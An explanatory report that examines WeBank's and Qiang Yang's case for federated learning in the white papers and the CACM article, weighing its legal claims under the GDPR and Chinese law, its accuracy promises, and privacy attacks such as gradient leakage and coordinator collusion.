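# Qiang Yang's writing on federated learning for non-specialists: the WeBank white papers and the 2020 Communications of the ACM article

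## The three texts, their authors and the method they present

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold, without any party handing its data over. A party may be a company, a hospital or a single phone. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends information about the model to a coordinator, usually a server, which combines what it receives. Engineers at Google introduced the method in 2016 for Android phones. From 2018, the AI department of WeBank, a digital bank in Shenzhen founded by the internet company Tencent, promoted a wider version for use between companies. The computer scientist Qiang Yang headed that department.

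WeBank's case for federated learning reached readers outside the field mainly through three texts. Two are editions of a "Federated Learning White Paper", from 2018 (V1.0) and 2020 (V2.0). The third, the CACM article, is a short opinion piece in the December 2020 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The argument is nearly the same in all three: separate organisations hold the data, privacy law makes it hard to combine them, and federated learning yields nearly the same model as combining them would, while the data stay where they are.

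### Qiang Yang

Yang studied astrophysics at Peking University and then took a doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland, according to *Prof. YANG Qiang*, his Hong Kong Polytechnic University profile. *2021 Global Report of Federated Learning Research and Application Trend*, a survey of the field from Tsinghua University (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), lists his later posts. He taught at two Canadian universities, was the founding director of Huawei's Noah's Ark research laboratory, co-founded the AI company 4Paradigm and headed the computer science department at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). His author note for the textbook *Federated Learning* shows that he kept his HKUST chair while he was WeBank's chief AI officer.

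Much of Yang's earlier research was on transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned on one task to help with another that has less data. A lender with twenty years of loan records in one city and six months in the next could use the first city's model as the starting point for the second's. In 2010 Yang and Sinno Pan published a survey of the field. The white papers start from a similar shortage, too little usable data in any one place, and one of the three forms of federated learning they describe comes directly from this earlier work.

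Yang no longer holds the WeBank post. PolyU's *Welcome On Board* (2025) calls it his previous role and says he joined the university on 1 April 2025 as half-time chair professor and its first chief AI officer. PolyU's *Establishment of Research Institute for Federated Learning (RIFL)* (2026) reports that the university opened the institute a year later with Yang as director. Its co-director, Yang Liu, co-wrote the CACM article and led research in WeBank's AI department from 2018 to 2021, according to her personal website, *Liu, Yang (刘洋)*.

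### Google's method for phones

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. A phone keyboard uses such a model to guess the next word, and the obvious way to train it is to collect what millions of people type and store it in a data centre. H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google proposed training the model while leaving that text on the phones. They posted their paper in 2016 and presented it at a conference in 2017, so some accounts date it to 2016 and others to 2017.

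The procedure runs in rounds. A server sends the current model to a selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own data for a while and returns the changed parameters. The server then averages them:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here w₁ stands for the parameters the first phone sends back and n₁ for the number of examples on it, so a phone with 300 examples counts three times as much as a phone with 100. The average becomes the starting model for the next round.

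Phones have slow and unreliable connections, so the number of rounds matters a lot. When McMahan's group tested the procedure on five kinds of model and four datasets, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a standard method in which all the machines synchronise after every small step. In 2017 another Google team added a protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the phones' contributions without revealing any single phone's share. By February 2019, according to a news item that Zhang and colleagues collected, Google had tens of millions of phones training in this way.

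### From one company's users to several companies

All those phones belong to one company's users and record the same kind of data, so a given parameter means the same thing on every phone. Otherwise, the average would be meaningless. A bank with data on its customers' incomes and a shop with data on their purchases have no matching parameters to average.

The CACM article, *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving AI* (Cheng, Liu, Chen and Yang, 2020), describes Google's system as a business-to-consumer design and credits WeBank's researchers with extending it to business-to-business use, where each party has different features. Zhang and colleagues date this "broad" federated learning to 2018 and also credit Yang's team with it.

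That credit is a little generous, because the idea of federated learning across companies was already in print, under the same name, before WeBank's white paper. The reference list that accompanies the English text of V1.0 includes a 2017 paper by Hardy, Henecka and colleagues, "Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data", and the bank-and-shop case involves data of this kind. The WeBank group put the cases into one scheme, added a third form from transfer learning, and built software for all of them.

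The scheme starts from a table of data. Each row is a customer and each column is a feature, a recorded fact about that customer. One column may hold the label, the value to predict, such as whether a loan went bad. The forms differ in how far the parties' rows and columns overlap. The examples below are WeBank's.

| Form | Parties | Customers (rows) | Features (columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Two banks in different regions | Almost all different | The same, because the business is the same |
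| Vertical | A bank and an online shop in one city | Largely the same residents | Different: income, spending and credit rating at the bank; browsing and purchases at the shop |
| Federated transfer learning | A bank in China and an online shop in the United States | Few in common | Few in common |

In the horizontal form, the two tables could be stacked on top of each other, and Google's averaging method works more or less unchanged, with banks in place of phones.

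The vertical form needs a different procedure. The parties must first find the customers they have in common, without showing each other the rest of their lists, and they train only on those customers' records. Suppose the model scores a loan applicant by a weighted sum. The bank can work out its part of the sum from income and spending, and the shop can work out its part from purchases. To correct its own weights, each side needs to know how far the total was off, which depends on the other side's numbers. The parties therefore exchange encrypted intermediate results, and a coordinator decrypts the final corrections. Each party ends up with the weights for its own columns only, so neither can score a new applicant alone, and the partnership has to last as long as the model is in use.

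Federated transfer learning is the least settled of the three types. For the Chinese bank and the American shop, V1.0 proposes transfer learning as the general remedy but gives no procedure. In 2020, Yang Liu, Qiang Yang and three co-authors published a procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe as the first of its kind.

Zhang and colleagues count eight horizontal and two vertical algorithms among the ten most-cited federated learning algorithms from 2016 to 2020. The two vertical ones are Hardy and colleagues' method and SecureBoost, which comes from Yang's group. Vertical federated learning, the form with the most obvious appeal to a bank seeking other companies' data, therefore had the least outside work behind it when WeBank made its case.

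### The white papers

WeBank issued V1.0 in 2018. This report relies for its wording on *Federated Learning*, a March 2019 page on a personal website that appears to reproduce part of the English version. The page's only credit is the note "Ref WeBank" beside a figure, so the text probably, but not certainly, matches WeBank's own file. It runs to fewer than 2,000 words. It opens with the shortage of usable data and European privacy law, then proposes federated learning as the solution, defines it, and explains its three forms with the examples in the table. The stated aim is to let industries use data across organisations while meeting privacy and regulatory requirements, and the closing paragraph describes a future in which enterprises "could win together". The text is written for managers and possible partners, with almost no mathematics and too little detail for an engineer to build a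 system from it.

The original was surely longer than the copy. The copy's closing paragraph refers back to a discussion of architecture and applications that is missing. Its reference list includes works on differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result), distributed computing and federated databases, subjects that don't appear in the copied text.

Most of what can be said about V2.0's contents comes from Tianchen Zhao's *Learn FedML* (2022), a set of reading notes in Chinese. The notes cover a definition, a condition on accuracy, the three forms, and comparisons with differential privacy, distributed machine learning, federated databases and blockchain. The reference list suggests that V1.0 may well have contained the first three comparisons already, although the copy has none of them. Only blockchain has no forerunner in the list, so that comparison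 is the most likely to be new in V2.0.

The change in authorship is much better documented. V2.0 appeared in Shenzhen in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues cite it under seven organisations:

- WeBank's AI department
- Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research laboratory in Shenzhen
- Tencent Research Institute
- the cloud computing and big data institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body
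- Ping An Technology, part of the insurer Ping An
- China Merchants' financial technology company
- a national engineering laboratory for electronic payment at the card network China UnionPay

The white paper was now closer to an industry position than a bank's brochure. Some of the seven had interests of their own, however. Tencent had founded WeBank, and both Tencent and Ping An Technology launched their own federated learning platforms in 2020. The citation lists no individual author.

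### The CACM article and the 2019 survey

The CACM article is credited to Yong Cheng, Yang Liu, Tianjian Chen and Yang. It appeared in English as a Viewpoint, the magazine's format for opinion, and is written for computing professionals who do not work on federated learning. It is about as long as the surviving part of V1.0 but more technical. It has the same opening on isolated data and new laws, then defines federated learning in five points and describes its three forms, the vertical procedure in four steps, and two systems that WeBank had put to use. One uses data from a bank and an invoice agency to assess loans to small firms. The other trains a model to spot objects, such as fires, in surveillance video from several companies.

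The article's last section covers the method's problems more openly than any passage in the copied part of V1.0. Cheng and colleagues list slow connections, parties whose data differ so much that training may fail, and the unsolved question of how to reward parties for joining. Three of the article's ten references are the group's own work, and the article cites one of these, their textbook, for more than fifteen separate points.

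All three texts draw on an academic survey by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019). *Federated Machine Learning* appeared in a journal of which Yang was the founding editor-in-chief, and by the end of May 2021 it had 986 citations, more than any other paper on the subject from China. It sets out the same two challenges and the same three forms of federated learning as the texts for general readers, and shares whole phrases with them. The survey, V1.0 and the CACM article all describe data as existing "in the form of isolated islands". V1.0 and the CACM article also share, almost word for word, a sentence about departments of one company that resist pooling their data. Its four authors had also published a Chinese article called "Federated Learning" in the magazine of the China Computer Federation in 2018, so the argument was attributed to named people from the start.

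Yang's name is on the survey and the CACM article, so a white paper claim that also appears in either one can be attributed to him. Any other white paper claim should be attributed to WeBank, since he may or may not have written it.

### The authors' commercial interest

Yang and Tianjian Chen made this case while working for WeBank, which both developed and used federated learning. Yang ran the bank's AI department, and Chen was its deputy head. The department developed FATE, a software platform for federated learning, and released it as open source in 2019. According to Zhang and colleagues, WeBank and Alipay filed the most patent applications on federated learning worldwide between 2016 and 2020. Yang also made the case to the finance industry, for example in an interview with the trade publication DigFin.

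This was more visible in some texts than in others. The white papers carried WeBank's name, and the CACM article states that the two examples it describes were both deployed by WeBank. The byline of the 2019 survey places Liu and Chen at WeBank but Yang only at HKUST, although he was already leading the bank's team. *FATE*, the group's 2021 paper on the software (Liu, Fan and colleagues), gives both of his affiliations. Huanqiu (2020) carried an endorsement of the group's textbook, *Federated Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues), that wrongly placed all its authors at WeBank. One of them, Han Yu, was a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to the publisher's page for the book.

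The argument may still be right, and WeBank knows things about its own systems that outsiders do not, but its reports of success need figures to support them. Cheng and colleagues write that the loan model performs significantly better than one the bank could build alone, and that they expect it to match a model trained on pooled data, but they give no numbers for either claim.

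## The argument from isolated data and stricter law

WeBank's case for federated learning comes down to five claims. They appear in roughly this order in V1.0, and in a shorter form in the CACM article:

1. Useful AI needs a lot of data.
2. Most organisations hold little data, and what exists lies scattered among them.
3. Competition and administrative procedure keep them from sharing it.
4. New privacy law forbids them to pool it.
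5. AI will therefore stall unless people can train models without moving the data.

The first three claims are mostly right. The fourth overstates the law, and the fifth was wrong as a forecast, although a narrower version of it still holds.

### Small data and scattered data

To show how much data AI needs, WeBank pointed in V1.0 to AlphaGo, the program that learned from 300,000 games and beat the best human Go players. Yang gave figures for ordinary organisations in his 2019 talk *GDPR, Data Shortage and AI*. He said a law firm that reviews contracts typically has 10,000 to 20,000 labelled examples, and a lender may have only about 100 large loans to learn from. The loan figure comes from 4Paradigm, the company he co-founded. According to DigFin's *What is Federated AI?*, the very largest banks and insurers may have enough data to manage alone, but mid-sized ones do not.

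In the talk, Yang treats small data and scattered data as separate problems, offering transfer learning for the first and federated learning for the second, and adds that the two often occur together. V1.0 calls both the "small-data problem", which makes federated learning look like the answer to both, though it often isn't. For example, three lenders with 100 large loans each would still have only 300 between them.

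The claim about competition does not depend on privacy law. WeBank's example is two departments of one company that refuse to combine their data because each looks after its own interests.

WeBank concluded in V1.0 that the data problem was "likely to lead to the next AI winter", a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse. Yang and colleagues were more careful in their 2019 survey and only asked whether another downturn would come.

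No winter came, largely because of an approach Yang had already described in his talk. A few slides cover "huge" pretrained models, which developers train once on an enormous body of data and then adapt to a task with few examples. One such model was trained on billions of Instagram pictures to process images. Another set of slides for the talk, Yang's *GDPR Data Shortage and AI*, adds the language model BERT. Developers later did the same with text from the web on a far larger scale. This helps a bank less with credit scoring, because no public text records which of its customers repaid their loans. The shortage is real for private records like these, and they provide the strongest argument for federated learning.

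### How far the law forbids pooling

WeBank put the legal claim most strongly in V1.0, writing that the GDPR had "nearly banned" companies from collecting, transferring and using user data on their own initiative, and that collecting scattered data in one place was "now illegal". One of Yang's slides says that parties "cannot exchange raw data by law". The wording is milder elsewhere. Yang and colleagues wrote that the law forbids combining data "in many situations", and the CACM article calls sharing "increasingly difficult, if not outright impossible". Meyer (2018) was similarly alarmed in *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem*, telling *Fortune* readers on the day the GDPR took effect that AI was about to hit "a major blockage".

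The regulation is less strict than that. Under Article 6, which Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* summarises, an organisation may process personal data if at least one of six grounds applies:

- The person has consented.
- A contract makes the processing necessary.
- A legal obligation makes it necessary.
- It protects someone's vital interests.
- It serves a task in the public interest or an official authority.
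- It serves legitimate interests, and the person's own interests or rights do not outweigh them.

According to V1.0, the user owns the original data, so companies cannot exchange it without the user's approval. WeBank wrote as if consent were the only legal ground for sharing data. The GDPR gives people rights over data about them, which is not the same as ownership, and a company with a strong enough legitimate interest can sometimes combine data without asking for consent.

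A company that collected data for one purpose and wants to use it for another must also check whether the new use is compatible with the old one. GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* lists the factors in this test, which include the consequences for the people concerned and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The techniques used in federated learning therefore count in the company's favour, but only as one factor among several.

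How far legitimate interests can support AI training is still in dispute. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), developers often rely on this ground already. A proposed new GDPR article would confirm that they may use it to develop and run AI models without consent. The member states backed the idea in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It is not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027. The privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). If it passes, claim 4 will be even weaker in Europe.

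California's privacy act is even further from a ban. According to Yang's slides, it lets consumers find out what data a company collects and with whom it shares the data, and lets them stop technology companies from selling it. A company may therefore sell data without prior consent until the customer objects.

Cheng and colleagues also misdate the act. Their CACM article, printed in December 2020, says it "will be enacted in 2020", but California enacted it in 2018 and it took effect in January 2020. Yang had this right in the 2019 talk, and Yang's later slides, *An Introduction to Federated Learning*, give the year as 2018. The error doesn't weaken the argument, but the article's legal section is thin. It covers three laws in three sentences, and its only legal reference is a law firm's handbook.

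Yang and colleagues understate their case on China. They summarise the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 as a duty not to leak or tamper with personal information, and to ensure that contracts for data transactions with third parties respect data protection rules. The rule about contracts implies that such transactions can continue. Tianjian Chen, who co-wrote the CACM article, described stricter rules to a Chinese audience. In the slides *基于联邦学习新技术连接数据孤岛* ("Connecting data silos with new federated learning technology"), Chen summarises the detailed rules for each sector as requiring user authorisation and a regulator's approval, with criminal penalties that can apply to individuals. WeBank's insistence on user permission may owe more to Chinese practice than to the European regulation it cited.

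Kolpakov's *AI transparency without exposure* gives a more defensible version of claim 4, that privacy rules, limits on cross-border transfers and the risk to a company's reputation make it difficult to pool large datasets. That difficulty is reason enough to look for an alternative.

### Whether federated training is lawful by design

Cheng and colleagues write in the CACM article that federated learning lets companies build joint applications "while complying with data protection laws and regulations". In V1.0, WeBank went further and made "no compliance violation" part of the definition of a federated learning system. Under that definition, every federated learning system is compliant, but the definition doesn't help a company determine whether its own system qualifies.

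V1.0 raises two legal problems. Companies move data without permission, and users may not know what a model is for. Keeping the data in place helps only with the first. A shopper may still not know that her purchases are used in a bank's credit model, even if the records never leave the shop's servers.

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, and training a model on customer records is processing wherever the records are stored. *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning*, a survey posted in November 2020, raised this objection before the CACM article was published. It concluded that federated systems "are not naturally compliant with the GDPR" because the parameters that parties exchange can contain sensitive information.

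The fullest treatment by European regulators is a 2025 paper by Spain's data protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. AEPD and the Supervisor, in *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), identify three places where a federated system may process personal data:

- **Local training.** Each party needs a valid legal basis for training on its own records. It must also be open about the use, keep the data to a minimum and secure them.
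- **The updates.** The party responsible has to assess, case by case, whether anyone could extract information about a person from what it sends. The two authorities think this is difficult and in most cases may not be possible, but they warn against simply assuming that updates are anonymous.
- **The finished model.** This needs its own assessment, since attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model or work out whether a particular record was used.

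The paper is not binding and states that it does not represent a policy position of the Supervisor. But it matches what the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had written a year earlier in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post for the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In that post, the regulator calls privacy technologies "not a silver bullet" and advises companies to test whether a motivated intruder could identify people at each stage.

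Companies must also be able to prove that they comply. *PoCoFL* (2026) describes a system that produces technical evidence that each party followed an agreed training policy, but states that such a proof "alone does not make a deployment lawful".

### China's law since 2021

China had no comprehensive law on personal data when the CACM article appeared. Its Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021, as The Global Legal Post notes. The law allows some processing without consent, but it has no equivalent of Europe's "legitimate interests" basis, so a company that wants to reuse customer data for business will usually need the customers' consent. AntTech's *Achieving "Computable but Not Identifiable"*, from the payments company Ant Group, counts 27 consent mechanisms in the law and calls the result an "authorization wall". WeBank's 2018 claims about Europe were somewhat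 exaggerated, but they were closer to the truth about China three years later.

General consent may not be enough either. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a hotel that had relied on blanket consent to send a guest's data abroad. A company that relies on consent needs separate consent to send personal data out of China. This rule would apply to WeBank's example of a Chinese bank and an American shop if the updates they exchange count as personal information.

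Anonymised information falls outside the law, so companies have a strong reason to argue that their updates are anonymous. A draft guideline from the secretariat of a national standards committee requires anonymisation to remove what identifies a person and to be irreversible, according to Mok (2025) in *Legislation Roundup*. An update would fail the second condition if someone could reconstruct a customer's record from it.

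At the same time, the Chinese government wants data to circulate. A finance-industry white paper, *联邦学习技术金融应用白皮书*, repeats the argument about silos and strict law almost unchanged. But it also cites a 2020 policy that lists data as a factor of production alongside land and labour, and a central bank plan that calls for orderly data sharing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *联邦学习场景应用研究报告* (2022), a report on uses of federated learning, argues that the 2021 laws gave data more room to circulate and be used. Companies with a stake in the technology, including 4Paradigm, contributed to that report. Even so, this kind of official encouragement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law simply forbids organisations to combine their data.

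### What keeping data local is worth

The best reply on WeBank's behalf is that data protection law is largely about whether the use of data is proportionate to its purpose, and federated learning makes it more proportionate. The GDPR's data minimisation rule requires an organisation to process no more personal data than its purpose needs, and a party that sends parameters instead of customer records discloses much less. AEPD and the Supervisor accept this, and add that a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data when there is no central store. Each party can also control who uses its records, which makes it harder for a partner to use them for another purpose later.

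These advantages can strengthen a company's legal case that its legitimate interest outweighs the risk to customers, or that a new use of old data is compatible with the original one. They matter most for sensitive data such as medical records. Brauneck and colleagues argue in *Federated machine learning in data protection compliant research* that strict application of the law shrinks medical datasets and can keep research results out of clinical practice, and that federated learning can ease these problems.

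Federated learning reduces the data that parties share, but each party still trains on as much of its own data as before. *SoK* (2025), a review of data minimisation in machine learning, calls the protection "leaky" unless the parties add further safeguards, because model updates can reveal training examples.

### A bank and a shop

Suppose the bank and online shop from WeBank's examples want to train a credit model together under the GDPR. In Yang's slides, each has seven customers, and four are customers of both. The bank has the label, such as whether a customer defaulted.

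The parties first match their lists, and both learn which customers they share, so the shop now knows that these four people bank there. Then they train on the four shared records by exchanging encrypted results. When one of those customers later applies for a loan, the bank sends the shop an encrypted identifier. The shop finds the matching record and returns a partial score, which the bank adds to its own. The shop's score is calculated from one identifiable person's purchases, and the bank may refuse her the loan because of it. That score is almost certainly personal data, whether or not the training updates are.

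| Duty | Under federated training |
|---|---|
| Justify handing over full purchase histories | Falls away |
| Secure the combined database and delete it in time | Falls away, because nobody builds one |
| Have a lawful ground for training on customer records | Remains for both |
| Check that credit scoring fits the purpose for which the shop collected its data | Remains, though encryption counts in the shop's favour |
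| Justify the list of shared customers and each partial score | Remains |
| Inform customers and respect their rights | Remains for both |
| Assess the risks in advance | Remains, and should cover the updates and the model |
| Protect one's own records and report breaches | Remains for both |

The purpose check is probably the hardest for the shop. Its customers gave it their data to buy things, and few would expect a lender to judge them by their purchases. Federated learning changes how the shop's information reaches the bank, but customers would object to the bank receiving it at all. In China the parties would most likely need the customers' consent.

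The partners would also share responsibility. According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), an organisation that decides which datasets to use for training may count as a controller, the party responsible for the data processing. The bank and the shop would make that decision together. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) describes a research consortium that handled shared responsibility with a joint controller agreement, and concludes that federated learning "does not change the fundamental legal rights and responsibilities" of its members.

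Under recital 146 of the regulation (official text on EUR-Lex), each organisation involved in the same unlawful processing should also be liable for the entire damage, and can then recover a share from the others. An organisation is exempt only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. The shop could therefore have to compensate a rejected borrower in full, even though it never saw the bank's records.

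## The promise of privacy and nearly equal accuracy

In the CACM article, Cheng and colleagues make privacy and nearly equal accuracy part of the definition of federated learning. They list five features:

1. Two or more parties want to build a model together.
2. Each party holds some data that it can train on.
3. No party's data leave that party during training.
4. The parties can pass parts of the model to each other under encryption, in such a way that no party can reverse-engineer another's data.
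5. The finished model performs about as well as an ideal model trained on centralised data.

An engineer can check the first three from a diagram of the system, but the last two are results that a system may or may not achieve. As with WeBank's "no compliance violation" clause, a company can't tell from the label alone whether a supplier's system protects its data. Google's researchers prefer a definition that requires only that raw data stay where they are and that updates be narrow and quickly combined, which leaves privacy as something to measure.

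### The accuracy condition

Yang and colleagues put the promise about accuracy into a formula in their 2019 survey:

|V_fed − V_sum| < δ

V_fed is the accuracy of the federated model, and V_sum is the accuracy of a model trained on all the parties' data pooled in one place. The vertical bars mean only the size of the gap counts. δ (delta) is the largest gap the parties will tolerate. In a made-up example, if the pooled model is right in 90% of cases and the federated model in 88%, the gap is 0.02. The system passes if δ is 0.03 and fails if δ is 0.01.

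The survey doesn't set a value for δ, so the formula is a way to state a result and guarantees nothing by itself. V1.0, as copied in *Federated Learning*, requires "the same, or nearly the same performance". In the notes on V2.0 in *Learn FedML*, the formula is missing its absolute-value bars. Read literally, that version would accept a federated model that was right only half the time, since 0.50 − 0.90 is below any positive δ. The omission is probably a mistake in either the notes or the white paper.

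A bigger practical problem is that finding V_sum requires pooling the data, which the parties say they cannot do. Researchers can run the comparison on data they are free to combine, but a bank and its partner usually have to trust the result without checking it.

### The loan model, step by step

In the CACM article's small-business loan model, the invoice agency knows how much each firm bills, and WeBank knows the firm's credit record and whether it repaid.

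A toy version of the data in Yang's slides shows why the bank wants the invoices. Two of the firms have the same central bank credit score, 600, but one has a 79% chance of paying late and the other 15%. WeBank cannot tell them apart using its own column, but it might be able to with the help of the agency's columns, which give billings over the past three and six months.

The agency and the bank first match their lists to find the firms they have in common. They then train with additively homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, without decrypting anything. Yang and colleagues work through the procedure for linear regression, where the model's output is a weighted sum of the features. Applied to the loan model, each round goes like this:

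1. The coordinator creates a pair of keys. It gives both parties the public key, which encrypts, and keeps the private key, which decrypts.
2. The agency computes its part of the score for each shared firm, encrypts it and sends it to WeBank. WeBank adds its own part and subtracts the true outcome. This gives the model's error on each firm, still encrypted, which WeBank sends back.
3. Each party multiplies the encrypted errors by its own data to get its gradient, the numbers that say how to change its weights. It adds a random number, called a mask, and sends the result to the coordinator.
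4. The coordinator decrypts the masked gradients and returns them. Each party subtracts its mask and updates its weights.

If the agency's true gradient is 0.6 and its mask is 5.0, the coordinator sees only 5.6.

| | Can read | Holds but cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agency | Its own invoices and gradient | The model's error on each shared firm |
| WeBank | Its own credit data, loan outcomes and gradient | The agency's partial score for each shared firm |
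| Coordinator | The total error and the masked gradients | Nothing, since it has the private key |

This arrangement is safe only if the coordinator keeps its key to itself. If it colludes with WeBank, it can decrypt the agency's partial scores, which WeBank already holds in encrypted form, in every round. Each score is a weighted sum of a firm's invoice figures. If the agency uses two features and WeBank knows the true figures for two firms, WeBank can solve for the agency's weights in each round. WeBank can then use two rounds with sufficiently different weights to work out the figures for every other shared firm.

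If the coordinator colludes with the agency instead, they can decrypt the error for each firm. The agency can then subtract its own partial score, leaving the bank's partial score minus the loan outcome.

The 2019 survey states the assumption that the coordinator is honest and does not collude with either side. Cheng and colleagues leave this out for their wider audience, and add that one of the two parties may host the coordinator. In the procedure above, that company would then hold both the key and the other company's encrypted scores, so only internal controls or secure hardware would stop it from decrypting them. Yang's slides also show a design for federated transfer learning with no coordinator, in which each party has its own key.

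Even an honest coordinator does not fully protect the bank's data. Yang and colleagues argue that the agency cannot work out the bank's numbers from its own gradient because it gets too few equations, one for each feature, to solve for the unknown error of each firm. This holds if each round uses many more firms than the agency has features, but developers often train on small batches of records. An agency with 200 features and a batch of 100 firms could usually solve for every error in the batch without cheating, using only numbers it already receives. If WeBank's weights all start at zero, the errors in the first round directly reveal the loan outcomes.

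### Published results

The CACM article gives no figures for its claim that the loan model is "significantly better", but Tianjian Chen reports in his slides that the model's AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.72, which he describes as a 12% improvement. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The rise is useful to a lender, although 0.72 is a fairly modest score.

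In an interview for DigFin's *Tencent’s WeBank applying “federated learning” in A.I*, Chen also said that the model had halved the number of defaults among these customers. This is harder to interpret because the interview gives no number of loans and no comparison group, and a bank can also cut defaults by turning more applicants away.

Both figures compare WeBank before and after it gained access to invoice data. They suggest that the data was useful, but they don't show whether the accuracy condition was met, because no one reports how a model trained on pooled data would have performed.

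A stroke prediction project in five hospitals tested the claim of nearly equal accuracy. Liu and colleagues report the same AUC, 0.814, for the federated model and a model trained on the pooled records, though the federated result varied more (±0.030 against ±0.014). Models trained at single hospitals ranged from 0.701 to 0.813, so the weakest hospital gained a lot by joining and the strongest almost nothing. Yang's slides also report near-equal results for a drug discovery prototype that used 14 datasets to simulate several companies' data.

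Both of these are horizontal projects. For the vertical form, which the loan model uses, Yang and colleagues have a mathematical argument. The encrypted procedure gives each party exactly the gradient it would have had with pooled data, so they call the model "lossless". That is right for linear regression on the shared customers. It is not exactly right for logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes such as default, because additive encryption cannot handle the logarithm in that model's error formula. Yang's slides replace it with an approximation:

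log(1 + e^(−z)) ≈ log 2 − z/2 + z²/8

Here z is large and positive when the model is confident and correct. At z = 1 the approximation gives 0.318, close to the true value of 0.313. At z = 4 it gives 0.693, the same penalty as for a blind guess, when the true value is 0.018. Training on this formula therefore penalizes predictions that are confident and correct. According to the survey, such approximations reduce accuracy somewhat.

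### How updates give data away

Without encryption or noise, an update can contain the very record it came from. Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ are the features, w₁ and w₂ their weights, and b a constant called the bias. If a party trains on one record, the gradient for each weight is the model's error multiplied by that feature, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone. Suppose the party sends weight gradients of (0.6, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.2. Anyone who sees them can divide:

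0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and 1.0 / 0.2 = 5

The record was (3, 5). Sending changed parameters instead of gradients would not protect it, because after a single training step the change is the gradient times a known constant. With many records in the batch, the division gives only a weighted mixture of them, which is much harder to separate.

The gradients that parties share can sometimes reveal their private data. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that an attacker could rebuild training images almost pixel by pixel from the gradients of a neural network. The attacker starts with an image of random noise, computes the gradients it would produce, and adjusts the image until they match the ones the party sent. Later attacks worked better by adding assumptions about the data, such as that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Briland Hitaj and colleagues had described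 a different attack in 2017, in which a participant in the training used the shared model to generate imitations of another party's data.

WeBank's researchers knew about this problem. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that gradients may leak important information and that early federated systems had no security guarantee. The CACM article, written for a much broader readership almost two years later, doesn't describe any attacks.

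Encryption stops the coordinator from reading individual updates, but the parties still see the combined result. This matters more for companies than for phones. The sum of updates from 10,000 phones reveals very little about any one of them, but if two banks add up their updates, each can subtract its own from the total and get the other's exactly.

### Where differential privacy fits

Differential privacy limits what the result itself can reveal about any one record. Formally:

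Pr[M(D₁) = t] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) = t]

M is a randomized computation, D₁ and D₂ are two datasets that differ by one record, and t is any possible output. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, including a person's record can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely.

According to Cheng and colleagues, differential privacy "still requires that the data is transmitted elsewhere" and reduces accuracy in exchange for privacy. A table in Chen's slides uses the same contrast to promote federated learning, which it presents as avoiding both the transfer of data away from the owner and the loss of accuracy. According to *Learn FedML*, V2.0 treats noise as a remedy for attacks on transmitted data, a remedy that federated learning supposedly doesn't need.

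The formula does not depend on where the computation runs, although they seem to have had one use in mind, in which an owner adds noise to a dataset and hands it over. M can also be a bank's training run on its own servers, so that no raw data move. In the usual method, the bank limits how much any one record can contribute to the gradient and adds random noise to the gradient before sending it. In the example above, noise might turn the gradients (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2 into (0.7, 0.7) and 0.35. The attacker's division then returns (2, 2) instead of (3, 5).

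The group's survey contradicts the CACM article on this point. It lists differential privacy among the ways parties can mask their gradients, and cites earlier work that used it to hide each participant's contribution to a federated model. Continuing this line of research, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, study noise in local training and derive a limit on the privacy loss that settles at a fixed level instead of growing with every round.

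The complaint about accuracy is fair, especially for WeBank's intended users. Hiding one loan among 100 takes far more noise, relative to the pattern the model is meant to learn, than hiding one phone among millions.

Google's researchers, writing for the same magazine in 2022, treated keeping data local and limiting what the results reveal as separate goals that need separate tools. Federated learning helps with the first because the server receives only narrow updates and can discard them quickly, while differential privacy helps with the second. They also described a way to combine the two that loses less accuracy. Each phone adds too little noise to protect its own data, but a cryptographic protocol reveals only the sum of the updates, which contains enough noise for a differential privacy guarantee. They acknowledged that most federated systems did not yet use such combinations by default.

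Google applied a formal privacy guarantee that year to a next-word model for Spanish-language keyboards. By 2025 it was also using a design in which phones upload encrypted data to secure hardware. Outsiders can inspect the code that runs there, and only results with added noise are released. The data do leave the phone, so the guarantee depends on the hardware limiting what anyone can do with them.

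### Yang's later work on trade-offs

Yang made his most sweeping claim about privacy in slides from 2021, where he wrote that the secure computation built into federated learning "can prevent any info leakage", whether of the model or the data. In the same slides, he included Zhu's image reconstruction attack and asked whether gradients are safe to share.

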